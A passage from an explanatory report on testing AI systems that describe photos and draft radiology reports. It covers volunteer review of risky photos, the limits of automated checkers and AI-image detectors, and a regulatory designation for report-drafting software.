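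The app could also send only the riskiest photos to sighted volunteers. Suppose a filter sends them 80% of the dark or blurred photos and medicine labels in the earlier example, and the volunteers catch 80% of the errors in the photos they receive. Serious errors would then reach users on about 0.64% of photos instead of 1.06%. Most of the remaining errors would be on clear photos, which nobody reviews. The estimated error rate for clear photos is based on two errors in 400 photos and has an upper bound of about 1.6%, so the evaluator should test more clear photos before claiming that the system meets the limit.

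Automatic checkers also need testing. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that two language models failed as checkers of radiology reports. The system in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reads only the report, so it can't tell whether the report matches the scan. Similarly, a checker that doesn't see the photo would accept a fluent description of a chair that isn't in it. Specialized tools make mistakes too. NewsGuard (2026) gave 15 authentic war photos to five programs that detect AI-generated images, and the programs mislabeled the photos as AI-generated 13.33% of the time.

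Some developers of radiology models are building human review into the product. In November 2026, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that the US regulator had given the designation to the company's software for drafting radiology reports. The designation is not clearance for clinical use. The company's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists' own reports were clinically acceptable in 79.6% of evaluations and an earlier model's drafts in 65.4%. The lower rate may be good enough for a first draft if radiologists reliably catch the errors and still save time. Neither percentage shows whether they do, which requires testing radiologists as they work with the drafts.
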